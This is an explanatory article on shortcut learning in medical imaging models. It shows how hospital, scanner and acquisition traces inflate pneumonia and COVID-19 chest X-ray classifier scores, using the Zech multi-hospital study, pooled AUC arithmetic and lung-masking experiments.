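# Hospital, scanner and acquisition shortcuts in medical imaging models

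## What a medical image records besides the disease

A medical imaging model is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a scan, a photograph of the skin or a picture of a tissue slide and returns a score for the likelihood of a particular disease. Developers build most of these models with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program until its scores fit the known diagnoses of many images. The scores can depend on features of the image other than signs of the disease. A letter in the corner of the film, the make of the scanner or the position of the patient's arms may be correlated with a diagnosis in one collection of images but not at another hospital.

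A feature of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the diagnosis in the available data but is not a sign of the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the name "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on such features. They wanted one term for failures that other researchers had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do sums but was watching its questioner. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, list "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as current terms for much the same problem, so a literature search has to include them all. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which may exist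 in the data without the model ever using it, from shortcut learning, in which the model depends on the cue.

### How a classifier learns from labelled images

Models are trained on labelled images, usually with 1 for an image that shows the disease and 0 for one that does not. In large collections, nobody re-examines every image to assign its label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, labelled 405 radiology reports from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York by hand, trained a text program on them, and used it to label the rest. Because such labels contain errors, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth".

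The model itself is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, its weights. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 of them. For each training image the calculation turns the brightness of the pixels into a probability p that the disease is present, and a formula called the loss measures how far p lies from the label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

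The loss for a diseased image is 0.51 at p = 0.6 and 0.22 at p = 0.8. The training software computes which way to move each weight to lower the average loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this many times over the whole collection.

Only pixels and labels enter the calculation. If a white letter in the corner raises p from 0.6 to 0.8 for a diseased patient, the loss falls by as much as if a shadow in the lung had raised it, and training strengthens the weights that respond to the letter. The letter is often easier to learn because it looks the same every time, whereas pneumonia varies. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the standard training method favours simple functions. Developers also commonly shrink large X-rays to small squares in which a large letter is still visible.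 Zech and colleagues, who used 224 by 224 pixels, warn that shrinking removes valuable findings and can increase reliance on other cues.

Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and more pictures with the same arrangement would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues note that in real data, too, shortcuts rarely disappear when the dataset grows.

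### Prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a hospital tries a pneumonia model on ten X-rays, four from patients with pneumonia and six from patients without. The prevalence (the share of images that show the disease) is 40%. The model scores the four pneumonia X-rays 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other six 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

If the hospital flags every score above 0.5, it catches three of the four patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves five of the six healthy patients unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth patient with pneumonia but also flags a second healthy patient, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 67%.

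The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The ten X-rays form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. The diseased image scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

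A doctor cannot work out how likely a flagged patient is to have pneumonia from these three measures of accuracy alone, because that also depends on prevalence. In the example, three of the four flagged patients have pneumonia. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 1%, only about four in a hundred flagged patients would have it.

### The traces of acquisition

Acquisition includes the device that makes the image, its settings, the patient's position, any markers, and the processing afterwards. Each of these can affect the pixels.

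- Side markers. The technologist who takes an X-ray puts a metal letter or token in the corner of the field to show left or right, or the software prints a letter later. Zech and colleagues found that such tokens often appeared in a way specific to one hospital. Fonts differ, and some images have lost the letter to cropping.
- Burned-in text and drawings. These are words such as "portable" that form part of the picture itself. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also met arrows, in a collection that drew partly on figures from scientific papers.
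- Greyscale. X-rays normally show air as black. Some archives store the image inverted, with air in white.
- Borders. The technologist narrows the beam to the part of the body under examination (collimation), which leaves margins of varying width. Later cropping and padding leave others.
- Detector, processing and compression patterns. Detectors differ in noise and sharpness. Manufacturers add software that sharpens edges or suppresses noise, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* describes such tools as generally specific to the vendor. An archive that compresses its files adds a faint texture of its own.
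- Position and view. The routine chest X-ray, according to the American College of Radiology, shows the patient upright, once from the side and once with the beam passing from back to front (the posteroanterior or PA view). For a patient in bed the beam usually passes from front to back (anteroposterior, AP). The heart then lies further from the detector and throws a larger shadow; in the Spanish X-ray collection that *PadChest* (2019) describes, the average heart outline was larger in patients lying on their backs. Shoulders, arms and chin move as well.
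- Ink, rulers and colour charts. Doctors draw on the skin around a lesion before they remove it, or photograph it beside a scale.

Tissue slides carry similar traces from the stain and the slide scanner. Medical images can also show signs of treatment, such as drains, tubes and electrodes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes these, along with borders, burned-in text and collimation, in its instructions for auditing a model that detects collapsed lungs.

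Hospitals record some of the acquisition details separately from the image itself. X-rays and scans normally come in DICOM format, whose header has fields for the view, the exposure time, the tube current and whether low pixel values mean black or white. An ordinary image classifier doesn't receive the header, but someone testing the classifier can use it to see which settings went with which diagnoses, if the dataset's publisher left those fields in.

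A radiologist can see some of these traces, such as the metal letter, but not others, such as compression texture or whatever lets networks tell a patient's sex or race from a brain scan. Clinicians generally cannot do this reliably, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). Even visible traces can go unnoticed. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used mobile X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images inverted and with distinctive lettering. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the images by hand, after a network had told the two departments' images apart without a single error.

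### One patient, from triage to label

An imaginary patient shows how such traces come to predict disease. A man of 81 with a weak heart arrives at an emergency department, feverish and short of breath. The triage nurse finds that his oxygen is low and has him put in a bed, and a few hours later he is on a ward. The doctor there wants a chest X-ray, but the patient cannot stand and moving him to the radiology department would be risky, so the doctor orders a bedside X-ray. The American College of Radiology recommends bedside X-rays for patients who are critically ill or unstable, or who cannot be transported.

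A technologist brings the ward's mobile X-ray unit to a patient's bed and slides the detector behind his back as he half sits. The technologist places a metal "L" near his shoulder to mark his left side, then takes a front-to-back (AP) image. The unit's software sharpens the image and prints "portable" in a corner, and the archive compresses the file. A radiologist reads the image and writes "possible pneumonia". Two years later, researchers collect the hospital's X-rays and use a text program to convert that phrase into a pneumonia label of 1.

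On the same morning, a 35-year-old woman with a cough walks into the outpatient clinic. She stands against a fixed detector from another manufacturer with her shoulders rolled forward, and the image has a printed letter above her shoulders. Her report says the lungs are clear, and her label is 0.

The lungs of these two patients differ, and so does nearly everything else in the two images. One such pair would do no harm, but hospitals sort patients this way by design, so the same differences recur throughout the collection. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of the bedside X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Bedside images are also common in research data. *Building a Benchmark Dataset and Classifiers for Sentence-Level Findings* (2019) reports 44,812 AP images among the 112,120 X-rays in a public collection from the US National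 Institutes of Health.

Even a modest link between disease and the machine used is enough to produce a respectable score. Suppose that, of the ten X-rays in the example above, three of the four with pneumonia and one of the six without came from a bedside unit. A rule that flags every bedside image and ignores the lungs has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 83%, the same as the model at its threshold of 0.5. The rule's AUC is 0.79.

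The old man's frailty is a confounder, a factor linked to both the disease and the appearance of the image, which creates a misleading association between them. His frailty makes him more likely to have pneumonia and is also why he is imaged with the mobile unit. An equally frail man with clear lungs would have had the same "L", the same view and the same lettering on his image. Pneumonia itself causes part of the association, because it can leave people too weak to stand. The disease then leads to the bedside view, but the view itself doesn't show disease in the lungs.

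A hospital's routine can carry information about its patients. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of laboratory records that looked at tests associated with patients' deaths. For 68% of these tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test predicted death better than the measured value did.

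Doctors also measure, mark and photograph the skin lesions that worry them, so rulers and ink lines appear more often beside malignant ones. Labeling standards can differ between hospitals too. The program that labeled Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. This standard was looser than the one used for the other hospitals' labels, which alone makes pneumonia look more common at Mount Sinai.

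The crudest shortcuts arise when researchers in a hurry take their diseased cases from one source and their healthy controls from another. Many early COVID-19 models were built this way. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray* points out that most of the published work took its controls from a collection of images of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, while the patients with COVID-19 were adults. Every difference between the two sources, including body size, then separates the diagnoses perfectly.

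### Internal and external tests

Before training, developers set some images aside. Zech and colleagues, for instance, used 70% of the patients to fit the weights, 10% to choose settings and 20% for the final test, and kept all images of one patient in the same group. An internal test set like this one contains unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test set comes from other hospitals. The mobile unit and the metal "L" are present in the internal set just as they were in training. At another hospital they may be missing or may go with different patients. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues did worse at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

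Published claims often don't make clear whether "validation" means choosing a model's settings during development or testing the finished model. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word because it can mean either. A reader who sees "validated on 5,000 images" needs to find out where the images came from.

### When context is legitimate

Doctors also use context. They read an image better when they know the patient's history, and a radiologist who sees a bedside view rightly infers that the patient is ill. Unlike a model, the radiologist knows where the inference came from and can allow for it.

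Doctors usually don't know whether a model's score reflects how the image was taken, so they may count the same fact twice. Suppose one patient in five has pneumonia, odds of 1 to 4, and that being X-rayed in bed doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The doctor on the ward knows that the patient is in bed and has already made this adjustment. A model that relies on the bedside view then gives a raised score. The doctor mistakes this for new evidence from the lungs and doubles the odds again, to 1 to 1, or 50%, although the model has added nothing to what the doctor knew. Badgeley and colleagues describe this danger for models that assist a radiologist. They are less concerned about a model that works entirely on its own, which they think can benefit from such information whether or not anyone knows that it does. That seems too optimistic, at least for traces of how the image was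 acquired. If the hospital buys a new mobile unit, or begins to X-ray stable patients in bed, the association changes and the scores become inaccurate.

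## Why internal test sets hide the shortcut: the pneumonia X-ray study

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model that does well on new X-rays from its own hospital also does well elsewhere. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this for neural networks that read radiological images. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained the same kind of network three times, on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both. For the pneumonia models, they used the Indiana images only for testing.

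Pneumonia prevalence was far higher at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Mount Sinai's patients were also older, averaging 63 years against 47 at NIH and 50 at Indiana. About 80% of Mount Sinai's X-rays with a recorded type were taken at the bedside, while Indiana's all came from outpatients. Curators labelled Indiana's X-rays by reading the radiology reports, while text programs labelled the other two collections. In the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) checked the Mount Sinai program on 122 reports. The program found 34 of the 41 that described pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

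The study's AUCs were as follows.

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |
| All three pooled | 0.787 | 0.871 | 0.934 |

A developer with data from two hospitals would normally publish the 0.931. It was measured on 30,450 images of patients the model had never seen. Yet the same model reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of that test set and 0.733 on the NIH part. Training on both hospitals hardly improved the ranking of patients within either one. The model trained on Mount Sinai alone had already reached 0.802 there, and the model trained on NIH alone did slightly better at NIH than the joint model. The joint model's advantage appears only when images from the two hospitals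 are ranked together.

### A ranking that ignores the image

After outside reviewers commented on the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that scores each X-ray using only the pneumonia prevalence at its hospital. All Mount Sinai images therefore tie for the highest score, and all NIH images tie for the lowest. This baseline had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

Anyone who knows how many diseased and healthy images each hospital contributed can calculate it. Let a be the share of the diseased images that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and b the share of the healthy images that come from there. Now draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. The diseased image wins if it comes from the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy one does not, which happens with probability a(1 − b). If both come from the same hospital they tie, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1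 − b), and a tie counts as half a win. In the remaining case the healthy image wins. So

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2

The test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. With the overall prevalences of the two collections,

a = (8,388 × 0.342) / (8,388 × 0.342 + 22,062 × 0.012) ≈ 0.916

b = (8,388 × 0.658) / (8,388 × 0.658 + 22,062 × 0.988) ≈ 0.202

and the AUC is about 0.857. The small difference from the published 0.861 arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test images than in its whole collection. The study doesn't state the prevalence p in the test images, but it follows from three figures that it does state, since accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. For the joint model at Mount Sinai these were 0.630, 0.950 and 0.451, which makes p about 36%. With that value the formula gives 0.861. The same trick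 works on other papers that leave out the prevalence in their test set.

For more than two hospitals, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give the general form. Their data are voice recordings, but the arithmetic is the same. Let dⱼ be the share of all diseased cases that come from source j and hₖ the share of all healthy cases that come from source k. Then

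AUC = Σ dⱼhₖwⱼₖ

summed over all pairs of sources, including each source with itself. The weight wⱼₖ is 1 if source j has the higher prevalence, ½ if the prevalences are equal and 0 otherwise. Their five collections, with 590 speakers and between 11% and 52% of them depressed, give 0.697.

### Pooled and within-hospital AUC

Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the baseline from the model's AUC and treating the difference, 0.931 − 0.861 = 0.07, as the contribution of the X-rays themselves. The baseline isn't a part of the model's score, and a model that ignored the hospital could score below or above it.

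Splitting the pairs behind the pooled AUC by hospital is more informative. In the pneumonia study, about 73% of the pairs consisted of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient. In 25%, both patients came from the same hospital, and under 2% consisted of a sick NIH patient and a healthy Mount Sinai patient. Given the joint model's known AUCs within each hospital, it must have ranked about 98% or more of the first group correctly to reach 0.931 overall.

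Part of that success may reflect real differences in the patients' lungs, which may have been larger between Mount Sinai's sick patients and NIH's healthy ones than between sick and healthy patients within either hospital. The model trained on Mount Sinai alone provides a useful comparison, because it could not have learned that NIH images usually carry a healthy label. By the same calculation, it ranked about 90% of these pairs correctly, so they were fairly easy even without that information, though the bedside view may explain some of this. Adding NIH images to the training data raised the share of cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly from about 90% to at least 98%, but left the share within each hospital about the same. This is what one would expect if the network had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

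A hospital uses a model to tell its own patients apart, so the relevant figures are the model's scores within each training hospital, 0.805 and 0.733. The pooled score of 0.931 also reflects comparisons between patients in New York and patients at NIH in Maryland, which no doctor needs to make. Had a developer reported only the two within-hospital scores, nobody would have expected 0.931 at a third hospital, and the 0.815 at Indiana wouldn't have looked like a drop. Zech and colleagues describe the Indiana score as significantly lower than the internal result. That is true of the pooled figure, but 0.815 is slightly above the higher of the two within-hospital scores.

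Pooling external images with the internal test set still hides the problem. When the study added the Indiana X-rays to the test set, the joint model's AUC rose from 0.931 to 0.934, although it was only 0.815 on Indiana's images alone. Nearly all of the new images were healthy, and the model only had to score them below those of the sick patients from Mount Sinai. A model can therefore be accurately described as "tested on data from three hospitals, including one it had never seen" when the pooled result is almost no evidence of how well it works at the third hospital.

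An AUC from a single hospital can conceal a shortcut, because a hospital pools X-rays from different departments and machines. The effect can be small. Of Mount Sinai's bedside X-rays, 28,841 came from the wards, where pneumonia prevalence was 41.1%, and 2,235 came from the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. With these figures, the formula gives an AUC of 0.51 for ranking patients by department alone, which is barely better than chance. Ranking them by whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside or in the radiology department might well give a higher AUC. John Zech, the study's first author, describes a suggestive case in his blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* A network trained on NIH images gave one X-ray a higher pneumonia score than 97.5% of the collection. According to its heat map, which roughly estimates how each region affected the score,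 the lower edge of the image raised the score most, and the most suspicious part of the lung lowered it most. Zech couldn't check whether bedside images were responsible, because the NIH collection doesn't record which X-rays were taken at the bedside.

### Why keeping patients apart is not enough

The study put all of each patient's images in one group, either training, tuning (choosing the settings) or testing. This prevents one kind of false success, in which a network recognises a patient's ribs or pacemaker from the training images and reuses that patient's label.

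Each hospital supplied patients to the training, tuning and test groups, and in every group a Mount Sinai image was nearly thirty times as likely to carry a pneumonia label as an NIH image. Weights that respond to Mount Sinai's lettering or image processing therefore lower the training loss. Zech and colleagues stopped training when the loss on the tuning images had failed to improve for three passes through the data. This rule does not detect the shortcut, because the tuning loss also falls as the network learns to recognise the hospital. Recognising the hospital improves the results on the test images for the same reason.

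This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises peculiarities of its training images and does badly on any new ones. Tuning and test sets are designed to catch overfitting, and they did so here, but they cannot catch a rule that holds for every patient group drawn from the same hospitals and fails outside them. A larger test set does not help either. The 95% confidence interval around 0.931 (0.927 to 0.936) describes how much the result might vary with another random draw of patients from the same two hospitals in the same proportions.

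Repeating the split many times has the same weakness. Polak and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the speakers serves once as the test set, and they kept all recordings of one speaker together. To test how well a model could predict the labels from a recording's source alone, they shuffled the depression labels among the speakers within each collection. Each collection kept its number of speakers labelled depressed, so a recording could predict the label only by revealing which collection it came from. They then compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on a collection left out of training. The gap was 0.003 with three collections, where the baseline was 0.567, and 0.060 with all five, where the baseline was 0.697. They had at most three configurations and sensibly did not fit a curve to them.

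The same check would work for X-rays, and it needs no external data. A developer shuffles the labels within each hospital, retrains the model, and computes the pooled AUC on test images with labels shuffled in the same way. Any AUC above 0.5, beyond chance variation, comes from telling the hospitals apart.

### How the network could tell

This can happen only if an image contains a site signature, meaning anything, visible or not, that reveals which hospital, department or scanner produced it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The network that distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department made no errors on 6,254 test images. Inverted greyscale, which the team noticed only afterwards, may have been enough to tell them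 apart.

The metal side markers were especially influential clues to the hospital, but removing them would not have been enough to hide it. The researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and measured how well each region identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and the corners contributed most.

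Later work has found site signatures in much smaller pieces of the image. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, cut an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of chest X-rays in four public collections. From that patch alone, a network identified the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), a network identified the source of 98.96% of images with everything but the heart and lungs blacked out. Identical processing doesn't remove the signature either. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, removed labels and background from mammograms in three collections and applied the same conversion, cropping and brightness scaling to all of them. A simple classifier still told the collections apart with an AUC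 of 0.9998.

That mammography study is also a reason not to read too much into such figures. Adding diseased images from two outside collections to the training data of a Canadian screening model lowered its AUC on Canadian test images from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. The paper attributes the fall to the classifier being drawn towards detecting the source of an image. If so, the model should have done very well on the study's other test sets, which mixed in diseased images from the outside collections but no healthy ones. With no healthy outside images, b is 0 and the site-only baseline is (1 + a)/2, or 0.9 if outside images make up four fifths of the diseased ones. Given the sizes of the collections, they probably made up at least that much. The models scored about 0.65, so they don't seem to have made much use of the source signature, though it was clearly present in the images.

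### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks actually used the hospital to predict pneumonia by varying how strongly the two were linked. They drew five new collections from their data, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every collection, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each collection, then tested it on held-out patients from the same collection and on all the Indiana images. The baseline in the table follows from the formula, with equal numbers of images from each hospital.

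| Mount Sinai prevalence | NIH prevalence | Site-only baseline | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external results agree. As the gap in prevalence widens in either direction, the internal AUC rises and the Indiana AUC falls. Someone choosing among these five models by their internal scores would pick the one that did worst at Indiana. These gaps are realistic. In the full collections, pneumonia was 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, which is between the ninefold and ninety-ninefold differences in the table.

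The Indiana AUC would not fall if recognising the hospital lowered every Indiana patient's score by the same amount, because the patients' order would stay the same. Two things probably contribute to the fall. Once the hospital accounts for most of the labels in training, signs in the lungs can do less to reduce the loss, so the network learns them less well. Some Indiana images will also happen to share features with images from the high-prevalence hospital, which raises their scores for no medical reason.

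### Other reasons for a drop at a new hospital

A lower score at an outside hospital doesn't by itself prove a shortcut. Indiana's X-rays came from outpatients, who may have had milder pneumonia that is harder to see, and people rather than a program assigned the labels. Only 39 images had pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around the joint model's score of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that external results can also be better than internal ones, for instance when the outside hospital has cleaner labels.

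Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that chest X-ray models transfer badly between collections because the labels differ, not because the images do. They compared the original NIH pneumonia labels with other teams' labels for the same images and found very poor agreement, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of about 0.1. Models for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, however, transferred well between the same collections. They reason that if differences in the images were the whole problem, more than half of the findings would not have transferred so well.

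*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) adds to the already strong evidence that labels are unreliable. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of network on each of four public collections. All of them did well on test images from the collection they were trained on and much worse on most of the others. Two radiologists also reviewed 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each of two collections, and agreed with between 15% and 45% of the labels, depending on the collection and the radiologist. Given this level of disagreement, some of a model's apparent errors at a new hospital may be correct readings.

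The argument from the findings that transfer well is weaker, because a shortcut would also affect some diseases more than others. An enlarged heart is easy to see even in a small picture, so identifying the hospital improves a network's accuracy less than it does for pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible reason why adding a second hospital's images to the training data almost always helped their models for enlarged hearts but often harmed those for pneumonia. Bad labels can also strengthen a shortcut in pooled data, so the two aren't really competing explanations. Mount Sinai's loose labelling standard raised its apparent prevalence of pneumonia, and every additional pneumonia label there made the hospital a better predictor.

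The experiment with five collections avoids most of these objections. The labelling rules, scanners, type of network, number of patients and overall prevalence were the same in every collection, and the Indiana test always used the same 3,807 images. If Indiana's labels or milder cases had caused the drop, the model trained on the balanced collection should also have done worse there, but it scored 0.732 at Indiana and 0.739 internally. The small number of pneumonia cases remains a problem. The interval around 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one around 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819), and the published tests compare each model's internal and external results, not different models' results at Indiana. The result is convincing more because the pattern is steady in both directions than because of any single figure. The variety of pneumonia cases also changed along with the prevalence at each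 hospital. In the most extreme collections, 99% of the cases came from one hospital, so the network saw less varied examples of the disease. That could explain part of the loss at Indiana, but not the gain in the internal tests.

Compton and colleagues studied which patients the shortcut harms. They compared models trained on one hospital with models trained on two, for nine labels and every pairing of their four collections, and tested all of them on both hospitals. Instead of the AUC, they used the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for sick patients at the hospital where the disease was more common and for healthy patients at the other, and fell for the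 rest. A model that had only become better at reading X-rays would not be expected to do worse on any of these groups. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut does the most harm to patients who have the disease at a hospital where it is rare, and they have little effect on a pooled AUC: in the pneumonia study, they were the sick NIH patients, about 8% of all the pneumonia cases in the test set.

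## Covering the anatomy: the COVID-19 chest X-ray models

NIH and Mount Sinai each supplied X-rays with and without pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues could measure how well their model ranked patients within one hospital. Most developers of early COVID-19 models could not do this, because their diseased and healthy images came from separate collections. According to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020), researchers had proposed hundreds of models by August 2020, most of them trained on public data.

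DeGrave and colleagues call this arrangement near "worst-case" confounding. All the diseased images come from the first source (a = 1) and none of the healthy ones do (b = 0), so the formula for the site-only baseline gives an AUC of (1 + 1 − 0)/2 = 1. A program that only recognises the source gets a perfect score. A within-hospital AUC cannot be calculated, because no diseased image shares a source with a healthy one. Shuffling the labels within each source changes nothing, since they are all the same. The labels alone cannot separate the disease from the source, so a tester has to change the images. The simplest change is to cover the lungs and see whether a classifier still succeeds.

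### A black square over the chest

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, used chest X-rays from four public collections. Three predated the pandemic: the NIH images, Stanford University's CheXpert collection and the X-rays of young children from Guangzhou. The fourth held 144 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which doctors from many countries had uploaded. Maguolo and Nanni scaled every image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then painted a black square 300 pixels wide in the middle, which covers 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet, a fairly small network from 2012, to name the collection each image came from.

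With most of the lungs hidden, the network distinguished the COVID-19 images from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.928, from the CheXpert images with 0.987 and from the Guangzhou children's X-rays with 0.993. Maguolo and Nanni suspected that the network was identifying the collections by their contrast and image proportions, so they evened out both and repeated the test with a smaller square. The AUCs fell only to 0.921, 0.957 and 0.974.

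The network's task was to identify each image's source, but in these data the images from the COVID-19 collection are exactly the images labelled COVID-19. A COVID-19 detector could therefore achieve the same figures with hardly any lung visible. Maguolo and Nanni describe an early model that was 98% accurate on 50 images from this COVID-19 collection and 50 from Guangzhou, but that accuracy is not evidence that the model had learned anything about the disease.

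In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the older collections, again with the centre of each image blacked out, and took the healthy test images from the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the third collection was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was Guangzhou. The network classified nearly every image as COVID-19. Their explanation is that the COVID-19 images came from so many places that they had no common look, so the network learned to recognise the two older collections and treated anything unfamiliar as COVID-19, especially the children's X-rays from Guangzhou. A model that had failed to learn the disease would have an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC well below that is a sign that a shortcut is making the model rate healthy images as more likely to show COVID-19 than images from patients who have it.

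### How to run the test

Covering the anatomy with a fixed square is quick but crude. Later studies used a segmentation program to outline the lungs in each image. Their methods suggest the following procedure.

1. Outline the lungs, widen the outline by a margin, black out everything inside it, and check a sample by eye.
2. Train a new network on the covered images and test it on covered images of other patients.
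3. Run the original model, trained on full images, on the same covered test images.
4. Repeat both with only the lungs visible.
5. Compare the results with a simple model that knows only the patient's age and sex and the view.

If the new network's AUC in step 2 is clearly above 0.5, the collection contains clues outside the lungs, but the original model may never have used them. Step 3 tests the original model itself, but that model was not trained on X-rays with a hole in them and may fail simply because the images are unfamiliar. A high score in step 3 is therefore more informative than a low one. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* warns of the reverse problem, that a network trained on cut-out lungs cannot simply be run on whole X-rays.

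In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) covered more and more of the lungs in X-rays from three collections of ordinary pneumonia, training a network at each stage. They reasoned that in an unbiased collection the AUC should fall to 0.5 once the lungs were fully covered. It was still almost 0.88 on PadChest, the Spanish collection, 0.79 on NIH images that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had relabelled, and 0.74 on CheXpert. Differences in hospital or the use of bedside views can't explain the PadChest result, because both the sick and the healthy patients came from one hospital and the researchers had kept only back-to-front (PA) images.

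In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran all five steps on PadChest for five findings. Newly trained networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74 when a black rectangle covered the lungs. A model given only birth year, sex and view reached 0.60, so those three facts account for only part of the result. The networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along a tight outline and shown alone, results for pneumonia and two other findings were near or below chance. The unfamiliar look of the cut-out images may explain some of that drop, but it cannot explain why the same networks did well when the lungs were missing.

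### When the cover misleads

If a cover leaves some lung visible, a model that detects real signs of disease can be mistaken for one that relies on shortcuts. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) notes that COVID-19 can produce dense patches at the edge of the lung, where a central square is most likely to miss them. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues criticise Maguolo and Nanni's square for this reason. The objection does little to weaken the main result, because the network also distinguished NIH images from CheXpert images with an AUC of 0.999, and neither collection contained any COVID-19 cases.

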